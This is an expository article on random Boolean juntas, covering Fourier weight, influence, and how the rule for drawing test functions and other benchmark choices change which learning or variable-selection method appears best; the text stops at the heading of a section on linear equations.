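# How the way random juntas are drawn changes which learning and interpretability methods appear to win

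## Juntas, Fourier weight and the parts of a junta benchmark

A Boolean function takes a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and returns a single bit. A junta is a Boolean function whose output depends on only a few of its input bits. The word comes from politics, where a junta is a small group that makes the decisions. Learning theorists use juntas to study how irrelevant information affects learning algorithms. People who build neural networks, or tools for explaining what a network has learned, use them as test problems whose correct answers are known. Benchmark designers often draw their test juntas at random, and how they draw them can determine which method performs best.

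### Three variables among a thousand

A *k-junta* on n inputs is a Boolean function whose value depends on at most k of them. An input variable is *relevant* if there is at least one input string on which flipping that bit, and nothing else, changes the output. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives an example with n = 1,000:

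f = (x₁ AND NOT x₃₇₅) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₈₈₈)

Here x₁ determines which other bit sets the output. When x₁ is 1, the output is the opposite of x₃₇₅, and when x₁ is 0, the output equals x₈₈₈. The remaining 997 bits don't affect the output, so a truth table with eight rows describes the function on all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs.

| x₁ | x₃₇₅ | x₈₈₈ | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
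| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A list of relevant variables and a truth table on them completely describe any junta, and *Learning Juntas* (Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio, 2003) defines the class this way. With k variables the table has 2ᵏ rows, so there are 2 to the power 2ᵏ ways to fill it in. That gives 256 tables for k = 3, 65,536 for k = 4 and about 10⁷⁷ for k = 8. Nobody can test a method on all the tables for k = 8, so the benchmark designer has to pick some, and the rule for picking them is the *target distribution*.

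### Why people test on juntas

Avrim Blum posed the problem of learning juntas in 1994 and developed it with Pat Langley in a 1997 survey of how learning algorithms select features. They were interested in a common situation in machine learning, where each example has many attributes but the label depends on only a few, and the learner doesn't know which. Mossel and colleagues give an example from biology, where each example might be a long DNA sequence and the label some property that depends on a short active part. The junta problem is a simplified version in which the learner sees random bit strings with their labels and has to recover the function that relates them.

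Brute force, which tries every set of k variables and checks whether some truth table on them fits the data, always works in principle. But there are about 166 million sets of three variables out of a thousand, and more than 10¹⁹ sets of eight. Faster algorithms exist when the inputs are uniformly random, but they only shrink the exponent. In *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields*, Chandrasekaran and Klivans (2025) put the best running times at roughly n^(0.7k) and n^(0.6k), compared with nᵏ for brute force. When the inputs may follow any distribution, Servedio reports nothing faster than brute force.

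These worst-case statements, however, concern the hardest juntas in the class, which a benchmark that draws juntas at random may hardly ever produce. Blum and Langley had already noticed that almost every k-junta is easy to learn, as Mossel and colleagues recount, so the worst-case difficulty doesn't carry over to a random sample of juntas.

Juntas are useful to experimenters because the correct answer is known. The designer of a junta benchmark specifies the relevant variables and the full rule, and can check a prediction, a list of selected variables or a proposed formula against them. With medical records or photographs, nobody can say for certain which features determine the label, so it is hard to check an explanation method that picks out a feature. When n is small, a program can also score a model on every possible input, since 12 input bits give only 4,096 strings.

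*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) tests a training procedure that learns a logic circuit and then compiles it into a neural network, so that each part of the network corresponds to a known gate. It compares this procedure on random juntas with ordinary trained networks and with Espresso, a logic minimiser from circuit design. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (Talpir and Schneidman, 2026) examines which wiring patterns let a small recurrent network compute the most functions. For networks of three and four neurons, Talpir and Schneidman trained every possible wiring on every Boolean function of three or four bits instead of sampling.

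Full enumeration is itself a particular choice of target distribution, because counting every table once gives the same average as filling each row with a fair coin flip.

### Writing a function as a sum of parities

Comparing target distributions requires describing a function by more than its number of variables. The standard tool is Fourier analysis on bits, and O'Donnell (2021) gives the textbook treatment.

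We write +1 for the bit 0 (false) and −1 for the bit 1 (true), in both the inputs and the output. This turns exclusive-or into multiplication, because the product of several ±1 values is −1 exactly when an odd number of them are −1. For a set S of variables, the *parity* of S, written x^S, is the product of the variables in S. The parity of the empty set is the constant +1.

Every Boolean function is a weighted sum of parities, in exactly one way:

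f(x) = sum over all sets S of f̂(S) · x^S

The weight f̂(S) is the *Fourier coefficient* of f on S. It equals the average of f(x) · x^S over all inputs, which is the share of inputs where f agrees with the parity of S minus the share where it disagrees. A coefficient of 1 means that f is that parity, −1 means that f is its negation, and 0 means that the parity predicts f no better than chance. The coefficient on the empty set is the average output and measures how unbalanced the truth table is. The coefficients on single variables make up the *first-order signal*, which measures how well each input alone predicts the output.

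The Fourier coefficient of any set that contains an irrelevant variable is zero. A 3-junta on a thousand inputs therefore has at most eight nonzero coefficients, and adding more irrelevant inputs does not change them.

Majority on three inputs, which returns whichever value occurs at least twice, is small enough to work by hand. There are eight rows.

- **Single variables.** Majority disagrees with x₁ only when x₂ and x₃ both oppose it, which happens in two rows. The coefficient is 6/8 − 2/8 = 1/2, and by symmetry it is the same for x₂ and x₃.
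- **The empty set and the pairs.** Flipping all three inputs reverses the majority but leaves the constant and every product of two variables unchanged. Agreements and disagreements cancel, so these coefficients are 0.
- **All three variables.** If the inputs are unanimous (two rows), their product equals the majority value. If one dissents (six rows), the product has the opposite sign. The coefficient is 2/8 − 6/8 = −1/2.

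Put together:

Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2 − x₁x₂x₃/2

For inputs (+1, +1, −1), the first part gives 1/2 and the second adds 1/2, so the total is +1, as it should be.

The squares of the four nonzero coefficients are 1/4 each and add up to 1. The squared coefficients of every Boolean function add up to 1, which is called Parseval's identity. Since f only takes the values +1 and −1, f² is always 1, and so is its average over all inputs. When we square the expansion and average it, only the squared coefficients remain, because the product of two different parities is the parity of a nonempty set, which averages to zero.

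The squared coefficients add up to 1, so each is a share of the total. Adding up these shares by the size of the set gives the *degree profile*, which shows how much falls on single variables, on pairs, on triples and so on. Majority on three inputs has 3/4 of its weight at degree 1 and 1/4 at degree 3.

### Influence and first-order signal

The *influence* of a variable is the probability that flipping it changes the output, for a uniformly random input. It equals the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients on all sets that contain the variable. For x₁ in the three-variable majority function, the sets {1} and {1, 2, 3} each contribute 1/4, so the influence is 1/2. Counting inputs directly gives the same value, since flipping x₁ changes the majority exactly when the other two variables differ, which happens for half of all inputs.

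Influence and first-order signal are easy to confuse, and Servedio's switch function shows the difference. In ±1 notation its expansion is

f = x₈₈₈/2 − x₃₇₅/2 + x₁x₈₈₈/2 + x₁x₃₇₅/2

The switch x₁ has influence 1/2, the same as the other two variables. But it never appears on its own in the Fourier expansion, so its first-order signal is zero. The output is 1 in two of the four truth-table rows with x₁ = 0 and in two of the four with x₁ = 1. A method that checks inputs one at a time against the label would find x₃₇₅ and x₈₈₈ but miss x₁, which selects between them.

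This can't happen in *monotone* functions, where switching an input from 0 to 1 never switches the output from 1 to 0. O'Donnell shows that the influence of each variable in such a function equals its first-order coefficient.

Four functions serve as reference points for the functions that random draws produce. A *dictator* copies one input. *Majority* returns the more common value, *AND* returns true only if every input is true, and *parity* returns the exclusive-or of all its inputs. They compare as follows on three variables.

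| Function | Weight at degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Influence of each relevant variable | First-order coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| AND | 9/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Parity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Dictator and parity are opposite extremes, although in both, flipping a relevant variable always flips the output. A dictator's single variable determines the output, while parity's variables provide no information about it unless the learner considers all of them jointly. An AND of many variables is difficult for a different reason. It is nearly constant, so most of its Fourier weight lies on the empty set. Each variable in a k-input AND has influence 2^(1−k), which is 1/128 for k = 8. At that size, a model that always answers "false" is right on 255 of the 256 truth-table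 rows without finding any relevant variables.

### What a designer has to choose

The statement "We tested on random juntas" leaves at least seven details unspecified. The table lists them, along with the settings that Ghoukasian and Kratsios used, which serve as the example because they are fully reported.

| Choice | Setting in Ghoukasian and Kratsios |
|---|---|
| Rule for drawing targets | k variables picked uniformly at random, then a fair coin flip for each of the 2ᵏ rows |
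| Input distribution | Uniform over all n-bit strings, without repeats |
| Label noise | None |
| Number of inputs, n | 12 to 23 |
| Number of chosen variables, k | 6, 8, 10 or 15 |
| Sample size | 500 examples up to all 2²¹ strings |
| Score | Accuracy on every input string where feasible, otherwise on a fresh uniform test set; mean of 20 runs |

Even choices that look like technicalities, such as the input distribution and whether examples are independent, can change how hard juntas are to learn. Chandrasekaran and Klivans call the hardness of learning juntas from uniform random bits "extremely brittle", because a small random shift in the probability of each bit makes the problem easy. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) proves that a two-layer network can learn juntas efficiently by gradient descent when the training inputs come from a random walk, so that each input closely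 resembles the one before.

Label noise can have an equally sharp effect. The usual model flips each training label independently with some probability η below one half. Learning an unknown parity from clean labels means solving a system of linear equations, which a computer can do quickly. Servedio writes that researchers commonly believe no polynomial-time algorithm can learn it from noisy labels.

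Changing the sample size alone can reverse a ranking. On 8-juntas with 15 inputs and 4,000 training examples, Ghoukasian and Kratsios found that Espresso, applied once to the whole table, reached 100% accuracy while their own method reached 83.8%. With 500 examples and the other reported settings unchanged, Espresso fell to 65.1% and their method led with 69.1%.

The choice of score can also affect how good a method looks. Talpir and Schneidman graded their four-neuron networks by the share of functions each network computes perfectly and by its average accuracy over all functions. Most networks look poor by the first measure because they get only a small number of functions exactly right, but by the second, most do well on the majority of functions. Neither score measures generalisation, because the researchers trained each network on the complete truth table to find out what it can express.

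Papers tend to spend the fewest words on the rule for drawing targets, often a single sentence about coin flips. This rule determines the degree profile, influences and output bias of the typical test function, and therefore how much first-order signal a method can find. A claim that one method beats another on random juntas applies to a particular combination of all seven settings, so a reader who wants to apply it elsewhere needs to know which conclusions still hold when one setting changes.

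## What a uniformly random truth table looks like

Ghoukasian and Kratsios fill the truth table with fair coin flips, which largely determines the function's degree, influence and bias even though none of them is specified. All three can be calculated from the k chosen variables alone, because irrelevant inputs add no nonzero coefficients.

### Every coefficient is an average of coin flips

The Fourier coefficient on a set S is the average of f(x) · x^S over the 2ᵏ rows x. In each row, the parity x^S is a fixed sign and f(x) is a fair coin flip between +1 and −1, so their product is also a fair coin flip. The coefficient is therefore an average of 2ᵏ independent fair coin flips for every S.

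Each flip has mean 0, so the coefficient has mean 0. Each flip also has variance 1, and the variances of independent flips add, so the sum over all rows has variance 2ᵏ. Dividing the sum by 2ᵏ divides its variance by 4ᵏ, which leaves

variance of f̂(S) = 2ᵏ / 4ᵏ = 2⁻ᵏ

The typical size of a coefficient is the square root of this, 2^(−k/2), which is about 0.35 for k = 3, 1/16 for k = 8 and roughly 1/1,000 for k = 20.

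O'Donnell sets this result as an exercise and suggests a shortcut. The squared coefficients always add up to 1, and all 2ᵏ of them have the same distribution, so each has an expected value of 1/2ᵏ. de Wolf (2008), in *A Brief Introduction to Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Cube*, adds that the coefficients themselves follow a normal distribution, which is a close approximation for all but the smallest tables. At k = 8, about two thirds of the coefficients lie between −1/16 and +1/16, and about one in twenty exceeds 1/8 in absolute value.

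The coefficients are uncorrelated but not independent, since their squares have a fixed sum. They are also linked by the parity of the number of 1s in the table. For k of at least 2, a table with an odd number of 1s has no zero coefficients, which is another of O'Donnell's exercises. Half of all random tables have an odd number of 1s. In the other half, at k = 8, about one coefficient in ten is exactly zero. Mossel and colleagues use the rarity of exact zeros to explain why almost every junta is easy to learn.

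### The degree profile is binomial

There are C(k,d) sets of d variables, where C(k,d) is the number of ways to choose d things from k. Each set has an expected squared coefficient of 2⁻ᵏ, so

expected weight at degree d = C(k,d) / 2ᵏ

This is also the probability of getting d heads in k tosses of a fair coin. The weight therefore centres on degree k/2, with a standard deviation of √k/2.

| k | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 and up | Degree k alone |
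|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | none | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 15.6% | 31.3% | 31.3% | 18.8% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 3.1% | 10.9% | 21.9% | 63.7% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.0001% |

At k = 8, degrees 0 to 2 hold 37/256 of the weight (14.5%) and degrees 4 and up hold 163/256 (64%). The top degree, where the eight-variable parity has all its weight, holds 1/256. At k = 20, nearly three quarters of the weight is in degrees 8 to 12.

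As the number of variables k grows, a uniformly random truth table gets larger and the expected share of its weight at low degrees shrinks. Across the sizes that Ghoukasian and Kratsios test, the expected share at degrees 0 to 2 falls from 34% at k = 6 to 0.4% at k = 15. If a method does worse on uniform tables as k grows, the cause could be the larger number of variables or the loss of low-degree weight, and a benchmark of uniform tables can't show which.

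These are averages, and a single draw can differ from them. If m sets count towards a given share, the variance of that share is 2m(2ᵏ − m)/8ᵏ. At k = 8, the first-order weight averages 3.1% with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so some tables have several times as much as others. Averaging over 20 draws, as Ghoukasian and Kratsios do, reduces the standard deviation of the mean to about 0.3 points. At k = 3, the first-order weight averages 37.5% with a standard deviation of 24 points, so the average is a poor guide to any particular function.

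### Influences cluster at one half

For any variable, the rows of the truth table form 2^(k−1) pairs in which only that variable changes. The variable's influence is the share of these pairs whose two outputs differ. When the outputs are fair coin flips, the two outputs in each pair differ with probability one half, independently of the other pairs. The influence therefore has mean 1/2 and standard deviation 2^(−(k+1)/2), which is 0.044 at k = 8. The Fourier formula gives the same mean, since half of the 2^k sets contain the variable and each has an expected squared coefficient of 2⁻ᵏ.

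So an eight-variable random table has eight influences that mostly fall between 0.41 and 0.59. Structured functions can be a long way from this.

| Function | Influence of each variable |
|---|---|
| Parity on any number of variables | 1 |
| Uniformly random table, k = 8 | 0.5 on average, standard deviation 0.044 |
| Majority of five | 0.375 |
| AND of eight | 0.008 |

The majority figure is the probability that the other four inputs split evenly, which they do in 6 of 16 cases.

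The influences add up to about k/2 in a random table, compared with k in a parity. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) divides this total by the number of inputs and calls the result sensitivity. Sensitivity is 1 for the parity of all the inputs and concentrates around 1/2 for functions drawn uniformly from all those on n bits. Untrained Transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent design, compute functions quite unlike a uniform table. In the paper's experiments, Transformers with random weights were heavily skewed towards low sensitivity, and LSTMs had higher sensitivity than the Transformers but still lower than a uniform draw.

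Normalized sensitivity divides by all n inputs, including the irrelevant ones, so its value for a k-junta is hard to interpret without knowing both k and n. On 20 inputs, a random 8-junta has a sensitivity of about 0.2, and the parity of eight inputs has 0.4.

Despite these influences, each variable's first-order signal is weak. At k = 8 there are 128 pairs of rows for each variable, and flipping the variable changes the output in about 64 of them. The output moves in the same direction as the variable in roughly half of those 64 pairs and in the opposite direction in the rest. The first-order coefficient is the difference between these two counts divided by 128. The difference is typically about 8, so the coefficient is about 1/16. A variable that changes the output half the time may therefore predict it correctly on only about 53% of inputs when used alone.

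Small random tables also may not depend on every variable. At k = 3, the eight rows form four pairs that differ only in a given variable, and the variable is irrelevant if the outputs match in all four pairs, which happens with probability 1/16. Of the 256 tables on three variables, 218 depend on all three, so about 15% of random "3-juntas" have fewer than three relevant variables. At k = 8 the chance of this is negligible.

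### Are random juntas near-parities?

On average, a random truth table on eight variables has 255/256 of its Fourier weight below degree 8. Servedio notes that a k-junta can be the parity of its k variables, which has no Fourier weight below degree k, so algorithms that estimate low-degree coefficients fail on it. This may be why random juntas are often said to behave like parities, but it is a fact about the hardest juntas.

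Low-degree approximations capture little of a random table when the number of variables, k, is large. Chen (2026), in *Low-Degree Fourier Threshold for Random Boolean Functions*, shows that determining the table requires Fourier coefficients up to degree about k/2, within a margin of order √(k log k).

Below that threshold, Chen argues by counting. Each coefficient is an average of 2ᵏ signs, so it can take at most 2ᵏ + 1 values. At k = 20 there are 21,700 sets of five or fewer variables, so there are at most about 2^434,000 possible lists of their coefficients, compared with 2^1,048,576 truth tables. Almost every table must therefore share its list with another table, and no method that uses only those coefficients can tell the two apart.

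Above the threshold, Chen truncates the Fourier sum at degree d and looks at the error in each row. The variance of the error equals the expected weight above degree d, which is the tail of the binomial distribution. Once the tail is small enough, the error is below 1 in every row at once, so the sign of the truncated sum recovers the whole table.

Threshold functions, such as majority and AND, are very different. They compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a cutoff. Chow proved in 1961 that the coefficients at degrees 0 and 1 are enough to identify each one among all Boolean functions.

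The same error analysis gives the accuracy of a low-degree approximation when k is moderate. Suppose the approximation keeps a share w of the expected weight. In a given row, it equals w · f(x) plus noise from the other rows with variance w(1 − w). If the noise is roughly normal, its sign matches f(x) with probability Φ(√(w/(1 − w))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Terms kept | Rows predicted correctly, k = 8 | Rows predicted correctly, k = 20 |
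|---|---|---|
| Degrees 0 and 1 | 58% | 50.2% |
| Degrees 0 to 2 | 66% | 50.6% |
| Degrees 0 to 4 | 91% | 53% |

These figures assume that we know the coefficients exactly, without sampling error. At k = 20 the low degrees are close to useless. At k = 8, a common size in experiments, 66% is still well above chance, whereas the figure for the eight-variable parity would be 50%.

A random junta does not typically resemble any one parity. If a Fourier coefficient has absolute value c, the corresponding parity or its negation agrees with the function on a fraction (1 + c)/2 of the inputs. To find the closest parity, we therefore need the largest of the 2ᵏ coefficients in absolute value.

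Schmidt (2013), in *Nonlinearity measures of random Boolean functions*, proves a general result on how far random functions are from simple polynomials. In the simplest case, the largest coefficient approaches √(2k ln 2 / 2ᵏ) as k grows. At k = 8 the formula gives 0.21, and an inequality in Schmidt's proof that holds for every k shows that the average largest coefficient is at most 0.221. So the closest parity on eight variables agrees with a random table on about 60% of inputs.

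| k | Average size of the largest coefficient | Agreement with the closest parity or its negation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.66 | 83% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 71% |
| 8 | about 0.2 | about 60% |
| 20 | about 0.005 | 50.3% |

For three variables the remark is true but not very informative, because every function, including majority and AND, agrees with some parity or its negation on at least 75% of inputs. Of the 256 tables, 16 are a parity or its negation, counting constants and dictators as parities of zero and one variables. Another 128 differ from the nearest of these in one row, and the remaining 112 differ in two. At k = 8, fewer than one random table in a hundred billion agrees with any parity or its negation on 75% of inputs.

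The closest parity's 60% agreement at k = 8 is not evidence of parity structure, because it is the best of 512 candidates, counting negations, matched against what is effectively noise. Other families of simple functions do equally well. *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025) describes one such approximation, which splits the truth table into blocks according to the first few bits and predicts the more common output within each block. Random outputs rarely split exactly evenly, so most blocks have a small majority. Fixing four of the eight bits gives 16 blocks of 16 rows, and the predictions are correct on 60% of rows on average, which matches the closest parity even though they ignore the other four bits.

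With six bits fixed the average rises to 69%, and with seven it reaches 75%. For an eight-variable parity, a predictor that lacks even one of the variables stays at exactly 50%. Ghoukasian and Kratsios trained their method on every possible input of random 8-juntas, but limited it to six variables at each stage. After one stage it was right on 72% of test inputs, whereas on parities it could not have exceeded 50%. The 72% is slightly above the 69% average for an arbitrary six variables, as one would expect from a method that keeps the most influential ones.

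A benchmark designer can also test directly for closeness to a parity, using a method that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld published in 1990 and O'Donnell analyses. In ±1 notation, the test multiplies two random inputs x and y position by position to get a third input, then checks whether f gives the third input the value f(x) · f(y). A parity always passes. In general, the probability of passing is one half plus half the sum of the cubed Fourier coefficients. In a random table these cubes are tiny and have mixed signs, so the function passes about half the time, typically within one percentage point of 50% at k = 8. The test takes seconds to run on any set of test functions.

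Except for very small k, a random table is a sum of many parities of all sizes, none of which dominates, so "near-parity" describes its spectrum poorly. At k = 8, the largest coefficient holds about 4% of the weight, and the largest 32 or so of the 256 coefficients together hold half.

### Multiplying by a parity changes nothing

The same point follows from a symmetry of the coin flips, without any estimates. Multiplying the output in every row of a uniformly random table by the parity of a fixed set T reverses some of the coin flips and leaves the others unchanged. A reversed fair coin flip is still fair, so the result is another uniformly random table.

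The coefficient of S, however, moves to the set of variables that are in exactly one of S and T. If T contains all k variables, each coefficient moves from S to the set of variables outside S, so weight at degree d moves to degree k − d. Mossel and colleagues use this step in the proof behind their learning algorithm. Since the distribution of tables stays the same, degrees d and k − d must have the same expected weight, as the binomial formula also shows.

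A uniform table is therefore exactly as likely to be close to the eight-variable parity as to a constant function or a dictator, so there is no more reason to call random juntas near-parities than near-constants. Random tables have most of their weight at middling degrees only because there are more sets of middling size.

Structured functions generally lack this symmetry. Multiplying three-input majority by the parity of its inputs gives

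(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)/2 − 1/2

which is true exactly when the three inputs are not all equal. The three quarters of majority's weight that lay at degree 1 are now at degree 2, and the new function has no first-order signal at all.

### AND has the same profile

AND also has the binomial profile, so the profile alone is not evidence of randomness. The AND of k variables equals 1 in every row except the one where all inputs are true, so it is 1 minus twice the function that marks that row. O'Donnell shows that every coefficient of a function marking a single row has size 2⁻ᵏ. Every coefficient of AND except the constant one therefore has size 2^(1−k).

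At k = 8 this gives 255 coefficients of size 1/128. Together they hold only 1.6% of the weight, and the constant term holds the rest. If we remove the constant term and rescale, the share at degree d is C(8,d)/255, which is 8/255 at degree 1 and 28/255 at degree 2. The expected weights of a random table give the same shares when we remove its constant term and rescale.

Similarly, in signal processing, a single click and white noise both have flat power spectra but differ in how their components line up. In AND, the signs of the coefficients make all 255 terms reinforce each other in one row and nearly cancel in every other, while the signs in a random table follow no such pattern. A degree profile uses squared coefficients, so it discards the signs.

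Influence does separate these two functions, since it is 1/128 for each variable of AND and about 1/2 in the random table. But a function can match a random table on influence as well. Take

(x₁ AND x₂) XOR (x₃ AND x₄) XOR (x₅ AND x₆) XOR (x₇ AND x₈)

where XOR is exclusive-or. Written with ±1 values, each AND of two variables has four coefficients of size 1/2, and the exclusive-or multiplies the four expansions together. All 256 coefficients of the result have size exactly 1/16. Its degree profile is therefore exactly the average profile of a random table, constant term included. Flipping x₁ changes the output exactly when x₂ is true, so each influence is exactly 1/2. Yet the formula fits on one line, while a typical random table on eight variables has no description much shorter than its 256 output bits.

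Cryptographers call such functions *bent*. *Digging Deeper* (2023) describes them as the functions that are as far as possible from all parities and their negations. At k = 8, the closest parity agrees with a bent function on 136 of the 256 rows, or 53%. By that measure, this short formula is less like a parity than a typical random table is.

The structure is visible under a different definition of degree. Schmidt writes functions as polynomials, with exclusive-or as addition and AND as multiplication. The degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term, so every parity has degree 1 and the formula above has degree 2. For a random table on eight variables, Schmidt's inequality implies that the best polynomial of degree 2 or less agrees on at most 72% of rows on average. The bent function is such a polynomial, so its agreement is 100%. AND has degree 8, but it is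 nearly constant and so very close to a polynomial of degree 0. To check whether a set of test functions is unstructured, a designer should measure the functions' distance from simple formulas like these, along with their degree profile and influences.

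## How each method finds the relevant variables

Every method for finding a junta's relevant variables measures some property of the function, such as how well a single input predicts the label. A property can be strong in one function and absent from another, so the best method depends on the function. The table compares majority, a random truth table, AND and parity, each a function of five variables with 45 irrelevant inputs added. It shows how many labelled inputs each method needs to identify the five variables with 95% confidence when inputs are uniformly random and every label is correct.

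| Method | Majority | Random table | AND | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-variable correlation | 430 | 1,950 | 15,600 | no number is enough |
| Low-degree Fourier search | 430 | 1,950 | 15,600 | 150 |
| Linear equations over the two-element field | over 250,000 | over 250,000 | over 2.3 million | 55 |
| Exhaustive subset search | at most 1,250 | at most 1,250 | at most 1,250 | 58 |
| Flipping one input at a time | 510 | 360 | 3,700 | 51 |

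The last row counts inputs that the learner chooses, and the other rows count random examples. Entries with "over" are minimum requirements. The rest come from general bounds, so fewer examples are often enough. The table omits kernels and neural networks because the theory gives only growth rates for them.

### Correlation with one variable at a time

The simplest method estimates the first-order coefficient of each variable xᵢ by averaging the product of xᵢ and the label, both written as ±1, over m examples. Irrelevant variables have a coefficient of zero, so the method selects the variables whose estimates are clearly different from zero.

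Suppose every relevant variable has a coefficient of absolute value at least c, and we select the variables whose estimates exceed c/2 in absolute value. We make no mistakes if all n estimates are within c/2 of the truth. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of bounded random quantities, any one estimate misses by more than this with probability at most 2e^(−mc²/8). Adding up the n probabilities gives a total of at most δ when

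m = 8 ln(2n/δ) / c²

For n = 50 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 60.8. Majority of five has coefficients of 3/8, which gives about 430 examples. AND has coefficients of 1/16, six times smaller, so it needs 36 times as many. For parity, c is zero, so more data doesn't help.

The figure for AND assumes that we use the raw labels. Because the AND label is nearly constant, most of the noise in its product with xᵢ comes from xᵢ itself. Subtracting the average label first removes most of this noise, and Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the smaller variance, then gives about 2,200 examples. A benchmark could therefore rank correlation well or badly on AND depending on whether it subtracts the average label.

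The figure for the random table is calculated with each coefficient at its typical size of 0.18. In any actual draw, some variables have stronger first-order signals than others, and some have none.

Greedy decision trees use the same signal. They repeatedly split the data on whichever variable most reduces the mixture of labels, a reduction often measured by the *Gini gain*. *Exploiting Product Distributions to Identify Relevant Variables of Correlation Immune Functions* (Hellerstein, Rosell and colleagues, 2009) proves that under uniform inputs a variable's Gini gain is half the square of its first-order coefficient. The gain is therefore 0.07 for each variable of majority, 0.002 for AND and zero for parity. A tree learner would have to consider all five variables of a five-variable parity jointly to have a basis for choosing its first split.

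### Why almost every junta is easy

For almost every junta this simple method is enough, and Mossel and colleagues show why with a short calculation. A first-order coefficient is zero only if the variable agrees with the output on exactly half of the 2ᵏ rows. When the outputs are fair coin flips, the probability of an exact tie is

C(2ᵏ, 2ᵏ⁻¹) / 2^(2ᵏ) ≈ 0.8 / 2^(k/2)

The exact probability that a given variable has a zero coefficient is 0.273 at k = 3, 0.140 at k = 5 and about 0.05 at k = 8. The probability that at least one of the k variables has a zero coefficient is at most k times this, which also shrinks towards zero as k grows.

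A nonzero coefficient has an absolute value of at least 2^(1−k), because it is a sum of 2ᵏ signs divided by 2ᵏ, and a sum of an even number of signs is even. Putting this value into the formula for m gives a number of examples proportional to 4ᵏ log n, so the running time is polynomial in 2ᵏ and n, written poly(2ᵏ, n). AND has coefficients of exactly this minimum size, so 15,600 examples are enough for any 5-junta on 50 inputs in which every relevant variable has a nonzero first-order coefficient.

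But "almost every" refers to large k. The share of random tables in which all the variables have a first-order signal is about 59% at k = 5, 72% at k = 8 and 98% at k = 20.

Smaller tables are usually learnable anyway, because finding one relevant variable is enough to start. Mossel and colleagues split the examples by that variable's value and search each part for further relevant variables, repeating until the label is constant in every part. Each split halves the data in a part, so fixing j variables leaves a fraction 2⁻ʲ of the examples.

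In Servedio's switch function, x₁ selects between x₈₈₈ and the opposite of x₃₇₅ but has no first-order signal. A learner can find x₁ by first splitting on x₈₈₈. Among the examples with x₈₈₈ = 1, the label is always 1 when x₁ is 0, but is 1 only half the time when x₁ is 1.

The procedure can't start on a function in which no variable has a first-order signal. Cryptographers call such functions *correlation-immune*, and mathematicians have counted them as ways to balance a cube. In *Balancing the n-Cube*, Palmer, Read and Robinson place equal weights on some corners of a cube and ask when the centre of mass is the centre of the cube. If the weighted corners are the truth-table rows with output 1, this happens exactly when each variable is 1 in half of those rows, which means that no variable has a first-order signal. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists the counts under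 *Balanced colorings of n-cube*.

| k | Tables with no first-order signal | Share of all tables |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25% |
| 3 | 18 | 7.0% |
| 4 | 648 | 0.99% |
| 5 | 3,140,062 | 0.073% |
| 6 | about 5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.0027% |

*Properties and constructions of coincident functions* (2015) gives the same figure for five variables in a table of correlation-immune functions.

Of the 18 tables at k = 3, two are constant, six are the parity of two variables or its negation, and two are the parity of all three or its negation. The remaining eight have one output on a pair of opposite rows and the other output everywhere else, like the function that is true when all three inputs are equal.

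The share falls quickly because every variable has to tie at once. *Asymptotic enumeration of correlation-immune boolean functions* (Canfield, Greenhill and colleagues, 2009) shows that for large tables with a given number of 1s, these ties are nearly independent, so the probability that they all occur is roughly the product of their separate probabilities. The share is about one in 200 million for k = 8, according to an approximation that Hellerstein and colleagues quote.

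The procedure can also get stuck after it has started. For x₁ AND (x₂ XOR x₃), it finds x₁, but splitting on x₁ leaves a constant in one half of the data and a parity in the other. At k = 3, 24 tables behave like this. Another 16 non-constant tables have no signal at the start, so the method fails on 40 of the 256 tables, or 16%.

At k = 5, the method fails on fewer than 0.2% of tables, even though 41% of all tables have at least one variable without a first-order signal. We bound the failure rate by taking each set of variables at which the procedure could get stuck, multiplying the probabilities that the remaining parts of the table have no signal, and adding the products. Given enough examples, a learner that looks at only one variable at a time will therefore find the relevant variables in nearly all random tables. This success is not evidence that it can find variables that matter only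 jointly.

### Searching sets of variables

A low-degree Fourier search extends the correlation method to pairs, triples and larger sets. It estimates the coefficients of sets of up to α variables until it finds a nonzero coefficient. All the variables in that set must be relevant, since any set containing an irrelevant variable has a coefficient of zero. Because the possible values of a coefficient are evenly spaced, Mossel and colleagues can round a close enough estimate to the exact value.

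The search stops at single variables for majority, AND and nearly all random truth tables. It stops at pairs for the function that is true when three inputs are equal, but has to reach sets of size k for parity of k variables.

With 50 inputs there are 1,225 pairs and about 2.1 million sets of five. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, and parity's single coefficient is 1, the largest possible, so about 150 examples are enough to pick out the right set of five. The difficulty with parity is the number of sets to check. Checking them all takes a computer seconds for five variables out of 50 but is infeasible for eight out of a thousand.

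### Parity as a system of linear equations

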